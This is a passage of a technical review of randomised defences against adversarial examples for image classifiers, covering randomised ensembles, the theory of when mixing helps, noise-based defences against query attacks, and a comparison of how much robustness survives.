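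The results for the Carlini–Wagner attack are also suspicious. When the ℓ2 budget doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 60% to 35%, while the mixture's fell only from 60% to 53%.

### Why the averaged loss is the wrong target

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) explain in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack failed because a change to the input that raises the networks' average loss as much as possible may not fool any of them. In earlier sections, attacks failed because their gradients were noisy or biased, and averaging over more draws often helped. Here the average is already exact.

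An attack that follows the averaged gradient can fail even when attacking a single classifier would work. Suppose two linear classifiers have borders at right angles, an image lies 0.8 from each border, and the attacker may move the image by a distance of 1. Moving it straight towards either border fools one classifier and lowers the mixture's accuracy to 50%. The averaged gradient points halfway between these two directions. A move of length 1 along it brings the image only 0.71 closer to each border, so both classifiers are still right.

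More optimisation steps would not help. If each classifier's score is the distance to its border, the average loss is 0.65 after the diagonal move, which fools neither classifier, and 0.58 after the move that fools one. Moving close to both borders raises the average loss more than crossing one does, so even a perfect optimiser would produce the diagonal move.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove two theorems about PGD on the averaged loss, both for ensembles of linear classifiers with two classes. The first shows that each step is identical to a PGD step against a single "auxiliary" classifier, with weights

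Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ are the weights of classifier i and λᵢ is a number between 0 and 1. The auxiliary classifier need not be one of the networks in the ensemble. If the networks' weights point in opposite directions, the sum can even be zero, and the attack stops moving. The second theorem follows from this. Even when every network classifies the image correctly and some allowed change would fool at least one of them, the attack may not find such a change.

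The theorems do not cover deep networks, but experiments show the same problem. A BAT mixture of two ResNet-20 networks had a robust accuracy of 61.10% under PGD on the averaged loss. Adding ten random restarts can only increase the loss the attack reaches compared with a single random start, yet the measured accuracy rose to 62.95%.

This also affects defences that train networks to have gradients in different directions. Such training makes the averaged gradient less useful, so an ensemble can look more robust under this attack even if a single change to the input can still fool most of its members.

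### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), counts how many networks a change fools, weighted by their probabilities. It starts with no change and goes through the networks from the most to the least probable:

1. Treat the network as linear near the current image, and find the closest border and the direction towards it.
2. Push the current change in that direction, far enough to fool this network if one step can reach the border.
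3. Scale the result to the step size and bring it back within the budget.
4. Keep the new change if the ensemble's expected accuracy is no higher than before, and discard it otherwise.

ARC repeats this pass many times. For linear classifiers with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC always finds a harmful change if one exists and all the classifiers are right to begin with, but not that it finds the most harmful one.

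The table shows robust accuracy for BAT mixtures. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network and data | Adversarial training, PGD | Mixture, PGD on averaged loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
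| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the mixture seems far better than a single network under the old attack but is worse under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of choosing the adversarially trained network and found that, under ARC, it was always best to use that network alone.

The ARC figures are close to what one would expect if mixing added no robustness. The tested mixtures used the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time. The other network was trained only on saved attacks against the first, and an attacker can fool it on practically every image. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, suppose that whenever an attacker can fool the robust network, a single change to the image fools both. The robust network's accuracy under attack is 45.66%, so the mixture's would be 0.9 × 45.66%, or 41.1%. The measured accuracy under ARC was 40.71%.

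ARC also did well against an ensemble whose members seemed to have different weak spots. DVERGE, a method from 2020, trains networks to resist each other's adversarial inputs. Each of three ResNet-20 networks trained this way was about 87% accurate on inputs built against the others, although attacks built against the network itself always succeeded. Choosing among them at random gave 43.36% robust accuracy under PGD on the averaged loss but only 14.88% under ARC. ARC's changes therefore fooled more than two and a half of the three networks on average, even though attacks built against one network rarely fooled the others.

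ARC may miss some attacks. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) proposes two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that existing attacks lack at least one. The paper introduces an attack called the lattice climber, with guarantees for two-class linear classifiers. Accuracies measured with ARC are therefore upper limits on these ensembles' accuracy under attack.

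### When a mixture beats its members

The failure of BAT did not settle whether a better mixture could work. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derive exact conditions. Let a network's risk, η, be the share of images on which an attacker can fool it, so that its robust accuracy is 1 − η. For two networks A and B, let P be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but never both with one change. An even mixture beats both networks if and only if

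P > |η_A − η_B|

and its risk is then ½(η_A + η_B − P). If the condition fails, no mixture does better than the more robust network alone. The theorem holds for any two classifiers, any data and any closed and bounded set of allowed changes, but it assumes an attacker who always finds the best change.

If an attacker can fool each of two networks on 55% of images, and on 10% of all images can fool either network but not both with the same change, then choosing between the networks with equal probability gives a risk of ½(55% + 55% − 10%) = 50%. The mixture's robust accuracy is five points higher than either network's.

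The theorem also explains why BAT failed. An uneven mixture of two networks can never be the only best choice, so the uneven probabilities found by trial and error were already a sign of a weak attack. BAT's second network has a risk of practically 100%. For the ResNet-20 mixture to help, P would therefore have to exceed 45.66%, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network. The attacker can fool that network on 54.34% of images, and at least 84% of these would have to have no single change that fools both networks. For ResNet-18 the condition cannot be met, because P cannot exceed either network's risk, and the robust network's risk is below one half and so below its robust accuracy.

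With three networks, the defender needs to compare only a few options: using one network alone, two with equal probability, all three with equal probability, or one network half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag give an algorithm that repeatedly attacks the mixture and lowers the probability of the networks that fail most often. The algorithm converges to the best probabilities if its attack is perfect.

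Another theorem bounds the risk of any mixture of M networks. If the individual risks in increasing order are η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the mixture's risk is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, …, η_M/M and at most η_M. No tighter bounds follow from the individual risks alone. The upper bound means that a randomised ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, which averaging the scores does not guarantee. The lower bound is very optimistic. Five networks, each with 42% robust accuracy, could in principle reach 88% together, but only if no single change to an input fooled more than one of them.

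Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extend the analysis to infinite mixtures. These include networks with Gaussian noise in the input or the weights, because each draw of the noise gives a slightly different classifier. For each image, they compare the total probability of the members that an attacker can fool, using a separate change for each, with the largest total probability that one change can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Their theorem is

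risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

A mixture therefore beats the best classifier it draws from exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the classifiers' average risk and the best one's risk.

Two examples show the range of what mixing can achieve. In the first, a circle of radius ε surrounds a single image, and the mixture contains every linear classifier whose border just touches the circle. An attacker can fool each classifier only by moving the image to the point where that classifier's border touches the circle. No single change fools two of them, so a mixture spread evenly over all of them has a risk of 0, while each member has a risk of 1. In the second example, the classifiers have parallel borders. If an attacker can fool any two of them separately, one change can fool both, so the gap is zero and mixing does not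 help.

### Training networks for a mixture

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 method, BARRE, keeps every network in the ensemble robust, which BAT did not. It starts with an adversarially trained network. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole current ensemble, including the new network. BARRE recalculates the probability of picking each network at regular intervals.

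The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC at 8/255. The middle column is for mixtures of networks adversarially trained separately, each from different random weights.

| Design | One network | Separately trained mixture | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 networks | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 networks | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, 4 networks | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

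This is the best evidence that a randomised ensemble can be more robust than a single adversarially trained network. The gains are 3 to 5.5 points. Most of each gain comes from having several separately trained networks, and BARRE's special training adds 0.3 to 1.6 points.

Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that these results are also far from the theoretical limit of 88% for five networks like the ResNet-20s. With two ResNet-20s, BARRE reached 44.38%, 2.4 points more than one network. If the two were equally robust, the theorem for two networks implies that P was about 5%. On the other 95% of images, either a single change fooled both networks or at least one of them resisted every attack.

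BARRE's main advantage is speed. With four ResNet-18 networks, it reached 52.13%, compared with 52.15% for MRBoost, a method for training averaging ensembles, but BARRE runs only one network per image while MRBoost runs all four. Networks trained for averaging are not always good for random choice. With five MobileNetV1 networks trained by MRBoost, the best mixture never used the last one.

### When a fixed classifier does as well

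With two classes, randomness is never necessary if the defender can choose freely among fixed classifiers. Let h(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier outputs "class 1" for an image x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that outputs "class 1" whenever h(x) is above t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the average risk of these fixed classifiers over all thresholds is no higher than the risk of the randomised one, so at least one of them does as well or better.

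Suppose an attacker can raise the probability of the wrong answer on an image of class 0 to at most 30%. The randomised classifier is then wrong 30% of the time. A fixed classifier can be wrong only if its threshold is 0.3 or lower, and 30% of thresholds are that low.

One of their examples has a point of class 1 with half of the total probability and three points of class 0 with a sixth each. The best linear classifier has a risk of 1/3, and an even mixture of two such classifiers lowers it to 1/4. But a fixed classifier that answers "class 1" only when both linear classifiers do has a risk of at most 1/6, because the attacker needs one change that fools both, which is possible for at most one of the three points. Its border has a corner, so it isn't linear. Mixing helped only because the defender was limited to linear classifiers.

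Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state this condition for finite mixtures in general. With two classes, mixing cannot help if the set of available classifiers is closed under union and intersection. This means that for any two classifiers in the set, the set also contains one that outputs "class 1" whenever either of them does, and one that outputs "class 1" only when both do. The set of all possible classifiers has this property, but the set of linear classifiers does not.

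A randomised ensemble can be replaced by a fixed classifier that takes a weighted vote of the networks. If the M networks are equally likely, only M voting thresholds need comparing, and the best one need not be a simple majority. A classifier that adds random noise to its input can be replaced by randomised smoothing with an adjustable threshold. These replacements run many networks or process many noisy copies for each image, while the randomised classifier runs one. Here too, random choice saves computation, but a fixed classifier can match its robustness.

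*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes another way to remove the randomness. The defender draws several noise patterns once and labels every input by majority vote over them. The number of patterns needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker, and with high probability the resulting fixed classifier is nearly as robust as the randomised one. The same image then always gets the same label, which the paper describes as desirable for critical decisions.

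### More than two classes

The result for two classes does not carry over to three or more. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies when an ideal randomised classifier beats every fixed one. Its method, taken from *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023), records which images of different classes an attacker could move to the same spot. A fixed classifier can give only one label at that spot, so it can protect at most one of the images that meet there, while a randomised classifier can divide its answers among their labels.

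Suppose five images of different classes are arranged in a ring, and an attacker can turn two of them into the same input only if they are neighbours. A fixed classifier can protect two images that are not neighbours, for a robust accuracy of 40%. A randomised classifier can give each neighbour's label half of the time on any input they share, which raises robust accuracy to 50% for every image. If there are K images and every pair can share an input, but no three can, the fixed classifier protects only one of the K images while the randomised one still gets 50%. The difference approaches 50 percentage points as K grows.

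Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for a finite set of labelled points, randomness can help for some choice of the points' probabilities if and only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- Some group of points can meet pairwise, but no spot is within reach of all of them.
- The graph that links points that can meet contains an odd ring of five or more, with no other links among its points, or the reverse pattern, in which the links and the gaps of such a ring are exchanged.

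With a per-pixel budget, if an attacker can move every pair of points in a set to a shared input, the attacker can also move the whole set to one shared input, so only the second condition can apply. Even when one of the conditions holds, randomness may not help given the points' actual probabilities, and checking whether the advantage exceeds a given size is computationally hard in general.

These theorems are about ideal classifiers on known data. If the attacker can never turn images of two different classes into the same image, an ideal fixed classifier already has 100% robust accuracy, so randomness cannot improve it. Real networks fail on many images that a better fixed classifier might get right. For them, the matching penny gap is more relevant because it depends on which changes fool the networks the defender has.

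The best probabilities for a randomised classifier can also change greatly when the data changes slightly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes in which an optimal classifier chooses each class with probability 1/3 at one point and has a risk of 2/3. If the images of one class move slightly, so that the attacker can no longer bring them to that point, the classifier should never choose that class there, and the best possible risk drops to 1/3. A defender who estimates the probabilities from a limited sample could therefore get them badly wrong.

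### Recent uses

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) uses classifier randomisation and ensemble learning against evasion attacks, another name for attacks with adversarial inputs.

Choosing between networks at random can also make sense when the attacker doesn't know whether the target network has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this as a game in which the attacker builds adversarial inputs on a substitute network. In one version, the defender's best strategy was to use an undefended network 11.73% of the time and a defended one otherwise. The result applies only to transfer attacks, because a white-box attacker would know both networks and the odds.

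*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies a related problem, in which people change their own data to get a favourable decision. It gives conditions under which the best randomised classifier beats the best fixed one, but notes that existing regulations may limit random decisions in some areas.

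## Small noise against attackers who can only send queries

Most attacks in the earlier sections compute gradients from the network's weights. An attacker who can only query an online service must work out from its answers how to change the image. The service can charge for each query, limit their number or watch for long runs of similar images. Athalye and colleagues did not count using up an attacker's computing time as a defence, but the defender can partly control the attacker's use of queries. Noise far too weak to stop a white-box attack can considerably increase the number of queries an attack needs.

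### Estimating a gradient from two answers

Let f(x) be the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. The network is right while f is above zero, so the attacker wants to lower it. To find out how, the attacker draws a random direction u, sends the image x and a copy moved slightly along u, and computes

g = u · ( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ

When the probe size μ is small, the fraction is close to ∇f·u, the slope of f in the direction u. If each number in u comes from a standard normal distribution, the average of g over many directions is close to the gradient, so the attacker can take steps like those of PGD. NES (natural evolution strategies), an attack from 2018, works this way.

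Other attacks search without estimating a gradient. They try a change to the input and keep it only if f falls. Square, one of the strongest of these, changes square patches at random positions. Both kinds of attack rely on the difference between the results of two queries.

Suppose the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every query. The two images get different draws, v₁ and v₂, and to first order the fraction becomes

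∇f·u + (σ/μ) · ∇f·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is the signal, and its variance is ‖∇f‖². The second term is the error, and its variance is (2σ²/μ²)·‖∇f‖² because the difference of two independent draws has twice the variance of one. The ratio of error variance to signal variance is therefore 2σ²/μ² for any network or image. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, on pixel values between 0 and 1, this ratio is eight. Repeating both queries about eight times and averaging reduces the error variance to the level of the signal variance.

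An attacker who estimates gradients gains more by spending extra queries on new random directions than by repeating old ones, because one direction gives only a very rough estimate even without noise. The noise multiplies the variance of that estimate by 1 + 2σ²/μ², which is nine here, so nine times as many new directions restore the original accuracy. Repeating each direction eight times would still leave twice the original variance, so the attacker would also need twice as many directions, or 16 times the queries in total.

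For a search attack, the noise matters when it reverses the sign of the difference. Under the same first-order approximation, this happens with probability arctan(√(2σ²/μ²))/π. In the example, the probability is 39%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Eight repeats lower it to 25%.

### Random Noise Defense

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) prove an upper bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs against this defence when the attacker sees the scores. The bound grows with (σ/μ + √2/2)², so at σ = 2μ it is about 15 times as high as without noise. An upper bound only limits how many queries the attack can need, so a higher bound does not prove that the attack needs more. The first-order calculation, which gives a factor of nine, is better evidence that it does.

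They then tested the defence on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 (12.75/255) and send up to 10,000 queries per image. They tuned the probe size and the number of repeats in the attacker's favour. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Bandit estimates the gradient using information from earlier steps, and SignHunter searches for the sign of each part of the gradient.

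| | No defence | Noise, σ = 0.02 | Noise-trained network, σ = 0.05 | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.6% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 89.5% | 87.4% |
| NES | 99% | 95% | 48% | 19% | 16% |
| Bandit | 97% | 52% | 16% | 38% | 11% |
| SignHunter | 97% | 77% | 59% | 52% | 26% |
| Square | 98% | 88% | 62% | 50% | 27% |

Noise of 0.02 on an ordinary network mostly delays the NES and Square attacks. Successful NES attacks took 843 queries on average instead of 466, and successful Square attacks took 762 instead of 137. On ImageNet, the same noise lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points, and Square still succeeded 90% of the time.

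The noise-trained network does much better, partly because of its training. Without noise at test time, it lowered the success rate of NES to 59%, although Square still succeeded 94% of the time. Test-time noise therefore accounts for most of the improvement against Square but little of the improvement against NES. Adversarial training alone beats the noise-trained network in three of the four rows, and adding noise to the adversarially trained network gives the best result in every row.

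Byun, Go and Kim (2021) independently proposed the same defence in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* and noted that it takes one line of code. In their tests on two ordinary networks, noise of 0.01 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet. Noise of 0.02 lowered it to 87.6% and 73.9% respectively.

### Larger probes and repeated queries

Doubling the probe size divides the error ratio by four. Qin and colleagues found that NES succeeded almost every time on CIFAR-10 when the probe and the noise were both 0.01. They criticise earlier work on small noise for overlooking that attackers can use a larger probe. But a large probe measures the slope badly, because the network is not linear over that distance. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the success rate of NES from 94.9% to 77.2%. A defender therefore wants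 noise larger than the largest useful probe, which is why defenders train the network to tolerate noise of 0.05.

The attacker can also carry out EOT by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Qin and colleagues conclude that this gives only limited help, because one term in their bound remains no matter how many times the attacker repeats the query. But with unlimited repeats the attacker would see the averaged network without noise, so the remaining term reflects a loose bound more than a real obstacle.

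The averaging experiment also used too small a probe size for NES. With noise of σ = 0.02 and a probe size of μ = 0.001, the error variance is 800 times the signal, and averaging ten repeats only reduces this to 80 times. Repeating each query ten times, with ten times the query budget, raised the success rate of NES on CIFAR-10 only from 52% to 66%. Square's success rate rose more, from 70% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 83% on ImageNet, even with the total fixed at 10,000 queries.

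Byun and colleagues object that averaging does not recover the original network's output. They give the example F(x) = xᵀx, whose average under noise is too high by dσ² for an image with d numbers. But this excess is the same for every x, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from another. For a real network, the average is a slightly smoothed version of the original, and since the defence answers with noise, the attacker wants to fool the smoothed version.

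### Noise in hidden features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the output h of an inner layer. The error ratio then becomes

(2σ²/μ²) · ‖∇ₕf‖² / ‖∇ₓf‖²

where σ is now the noise in that layer. The noise disturbs the attacker most in a layer to which the final scores are very sensitive. Sensitivity also makes the noise more harmful to clean accuracy, so the fair comparison is between defences that lose about the same amount.

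On CIFAR-10, a 19-layer VGG network kept 58.4% accuracy under 10,000 queries of the Square attack with feature noise, compared with 27.1% with input noise. Its clean accuracy was 94.9% in both cases. For the other three networks, with a similar loss of clean accuracy, the gap was only 0.3 to 4 percentage points.

Averaging the results of repeated queries removed much of the protection without increasing the total number of queries. When Square used its 10,000 queries for 1,000 steps, repeating each query ten times, the VGG network's accuracy fell to 23.1% with feature noise and to 3.2% with input noise. Combining feature noise with adversarial training helped, as it had with input noise. Under 1,000 queries of Square, a small network kept 32.5% accuracy with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with feature noise alone and 77.8% with both.

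### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) randomises only the scores, leaving the image and the network unchanged. It multiplies all the raw scores by one positive random number m, drawn afresh for each query. The order of the labels stays the same, so clean accuracy does not change. The ratio of any two class probabilities p and q becomes (p/q)ᵐ. If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the reported gap changes from 20 points to 10 for m = 0.5 and to 97 for m = 10. When an attacker compares the scores from two queries, the difference therefore mostly reflects the change in m.

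The table shows attack success rates on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with 10,000 queries and the same budget of 0.05. The last two columns are for m from 0.5 to 10 and from 0.5 to 1,000.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise, σ = 0.02 | Feature noise | Scaling, up to 10 | Scaling, up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 88.42% | 84.90% | 79.36% | 73.03% |
| Bandit | 100% | 54.92% | 57.48% | 25.73% | 1.56% |
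| Square | 100% | 79.02% | 70.94% | 59.85% | 43.05% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 60.27% | 45.12% | 18.83% | 17.85% |

The results on ImageNet were similar. The Square attack succeeded 75.45% of the time against input noise of 0.02, 77.52% against feature noise and 48.52% against the wider scaling. Dashtbani and colleagues did not include the version of Random Noise Defense that had been much stronger, which uses networks trained to tolerate noise.

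They also let Square average the answers to repeated queries. With ten repeats and 1,000 steps, its success rate was 74% against input noise of 0.02, 72% against feature noise and 43% against the wider scaling. With 25 repeats, it reached 95% against input noise. More averaging also weakened the scaling defence, but it took 100 repeats to reach a 73% success rate.

The wider range works so well because it hides nearly all the information in the scores. A service that uses it is in effect giving out only labels. About 99% of draws from this range are above 10, and the network's confidence in whatever label it gives is then almost 100%. The paper's calibration figures support this. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it equals the error rate when confidence is always 100%. This ResNet-18 has an error rate of 4.47%, and its calibration error with the wider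 scaling was 4.47% to 4.48%, up from 2.68% without a defence.

An attacker can also remove the scaling more simply than by averaging. In these tests the attacker receives the raw scores multiplied by m. Their Euclidean norm is multiplied by m too, so dividing the scores by that norm removes m completely after a single query. The gap between the two highest rescaled scores still reaches zero exactly where the label changes, so the attacker can minimise that gap instead. If the service returns only probabilities, the attacker can apply much the same correction to their logarithms until the smallest probabilities round to zero. The paper's adaptive tests of scaling all use averaging, so the success rates in the table may be far too low for an attacker who rescales.

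Dashtbani and colleagues found such a weakness in an older, non-random defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which bends the scores into a wave so that an attack following them downhill gets stuck. Their attack reverses direction whenever this happens, which raised Square's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%.

### The gradient-confusion defence

Because averaging can remove noise, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues proposed a defence without randomness in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026). For each query, the defence computes how the true scores depend on the pixels. It then searches for altered scores for which the gradient of the gap between the top two labels points as far as possible away from the true gradient. It keeps the top label and limits how much the scores may change. An image always gets the same answer, so an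 attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query.

They tested it with a tenth of the usual query limit, 1,000 per image. The table shows success rates on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, again at 0.05 for the first three attacks. BruSLe changes only a few pixels but may change them a lot.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise, σ = 0.01 | Scaling, up to 10 | AAA | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
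| Square | 99.38% | 80.52% | 47.31% | 43.41% | 30.71% |
| Bandit | 98.03% | 41.47% | 25.11% | 38.08% | 28.12% |
| SignHunter | 98.97% | 66.49% | 21.06% | 32.09% | 14.53% |
| BruSLe | 79.78% | 82.90% | 51.77% | 66.78% | 38.59% |

Input noise gave no protection against BruSLe, whose changes to single pixels are much larger than the noise. On ImageNet, gradient confusion lowered Square's success rate on a vision transformer from 97.90% to 33.83%, but AAA lowered it further, to 26.74%.

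The defence adds about 15% to the time per query and distorts the scores more than the alternatives. On ImageNet, the total change in the class probabilities averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.33 for scaling and 0.11 for input noise. That average exceeds the defence's intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence adjusts the scores again after the optimisation.

Javeri and colleagues explain the protection by the angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees. They prove that for an angle θ, a small random step changes the two gaps in opposite directions with probability θ/π. During Square attacks on CIFAR-10, the angle averaged 25° to 28°, which would mislead the attacker about 15% of the time, much less often than in the earlier example with noise. A gradient that is 28° off still points mostly downhill. The angle alone therefore does not explain why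 Square's success rate fell by more than two thirds, although an error that stays the same when a query is repeated hinders the attacker more than one that averages out.

The adaptive tests are weak. On the vision transformer, Square with ten repeats succeeded 24.04% of the time and the direction-reversing attack designed for AAA succeeded 30.12% of the time, both less often than ordinary Square at 33.83%. Averaging ten identical answers uses up queries without giving the attacker any new information. A proper adaptive attack would use knowledge of the defence to recover the true scores from the altered ones, but nobody has yet reported trying this.

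### Attackers who read only the label

Scaling and gradient confusion never change the predicted label, so they do nothing against an attacker who uses only that label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need dozens.

A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies. It moves this image towards the original by binary search until it reaches the border between right and wrong labels. It then queries the network with random small changes to that image, uses the returned labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the border, moves the image in that direction and repeats the binary search.

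Noise on the image does disturb this process. Byun and colleagues explain that near the border, a tiny disturbance can flip the label, and one wrong answer sends the binary search into the wrong half. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a label-only attack called SignFlip left the VGG network with 6.4% accuracy without a defence, 86.0% with input noise, 76.5% with feature noise, and 5.7% with AAA, which changes only the scores.

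These attacks are designed for reliable answers, but an attack can also be designed for noisy ones. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced 5% of the labels on MNIST at random, and the median change HopSkipJump needed to fool the network rose from 0.006 to 0.022. Their attack keeps estimating where the border lies and how noisy the answers are, and sends as many queries as that noise requires. With 10% of the labels replaced, it still needed a change of only 0.006, and used about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump did under the same noise.

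Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula explains why their attack needs so few extra queries. If a share p of the yes-or-no answers is wrong, the number of queries needed to find the border's direction grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 1.23 when 5% are wrong and 1.56 when 10% are. HopSkipJump had failed because of its binary search, even though the answers still contained almost all the information it needed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested their attack on several existing randomised defences and found almost no extra robustness.

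### Attackers who hardly need the service

A transfer attack takes its gradients from a substitute network instead of estimating them by comparing the target's answers, which is the step that noise disrupts. Qin and colleagues exclude such attacks, arguing that attackers rarely have the training data needed for a good substitute. Byun and colleagues describe training the substitute on the service's own answers instead. This requires queries, but the queries are ordinary images, and the defender has chosen noise that rarely changes their labels.

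Small noise is also unlikely to undo an adversarial change once the attacker has made it. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, an aimed change of 0.05 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image shifts the output about 140 times as much as a typical draw of noise with σ = 0.02. A change built on a substitute network is less well aimed and loses some of this advantage, but it fails mainly because the substitute differs from the target, and the noise has little effect on that difference. Noise of this size hinders a white-box attacker even less.

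## Why the protection is partial in every case

Noise added to the inputs of an online service slows down query-based attacks but rarely stops them. The other randomised defences also protect only partly, and some hardly at all. Unless an entry says otherwise, the last column of the table gives the accuracy left under the strongest published attack. Every attacker is white-box except the one in the last row.

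| Defence | Random part | Variants | Answers averaged? | Cost | Strongest published attack | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Self-Ensemble | Noise before every convolution layer | Unlimited | Yes | 10 to 50 runs per image; CIFAR-10 accuracy stays at 90% or more | PGD averaged over draws | About 40% under ordinary PGD, less with averaging |
| Randomised smoothing | Noise on the image | Unlimited | Yes, by vote | 100 runs to classify, 100,000 to certify; CIFAR-10 accuracy of 83% at σ = 0.12 and 47% at σ = 1 | PGD with EOT, beyond the certified radius | A proof for 49% of ImageNet images at ℓ2 radius 0.5 (74% for a 2025 version that first removes the noise) |
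| Random resizing and padding | Size and position | 12,528 | No | 1 to 3 points of accuracy | PGD, with or without EOT | 0% |
| BaRT | Choice, order and strength of transformations | About 12 trillion orderings | Sometimes | 11 points on ImageNet | PGD with better gradients and momentum | 25% for a rebuilt version, 6% for a tuned one (Imagenette, 16/255) |
| DiffPure | Noise that a diffusion model then removes | Unlimited | Not originally | Too slow for real-time use | PGD with corrected gradients | 48% for one answer, 39% for a vote of ten (CIFAR-10) |
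| Stochastic Activation Pruning | Which activations survive | Practically unlimited | Yes | 6.5 points and several runs | BPDA | 0.1% |
| Hierarchical Random Switching | Copy of each block | 900 | No | 0.5 points and 30 times the storage | Its designers' own targeted attack | 45.5% of attacks fail; no outside re-test |
| Randomised ensemble (BARRE) | Which network answers | 4 or 5 | No | Storage for every network | ARC | 47% to 52%, which is 3 to 5.5 points more than one network |
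| Random Noise Defense | Small noise on each query | Unlimited | No | 3 points at σ = 0.02 | Square with repeated queries | 5% alone; 73% with adversarial training and more noise, without repeats |

These results come from different datasets and budgets, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the number of variants is a poor guide to robustness. Pruning can produce far more networks than a mixture of five contains, but it keeps only 0.1% accuracy.

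Most of the defences that do better also rely on something besides randomness. BARRE trains all its networks on adversarial inputs, and Random Noise Defense works best on an adversarially trained network. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training and randomised smoothing as the defences that withstand adaptive attacks, both with serious limits. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack, while smoothing typically certifies robustness only to changes smaller than those already too slight to see.

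### Too little randomness

EOT is usually thought to succeed because it gives the attacker the correct gradient of a random network. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether attackers had needed EOT. They took published attacks on five defences, reduced the number of draws per step to one, and in some cases changed the number and size of the steps.

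| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic Activation Pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

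For random resizing and padding, the attack needed 200 gradients per image instead of 30,000.

Not all five rows are evidence about randomised classifiers. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and involves no randomness. The original attackers added noise themselves to estimate the defence's jagged gradient. Statistical detection uses noise to flag suspicious images, not to classify them.

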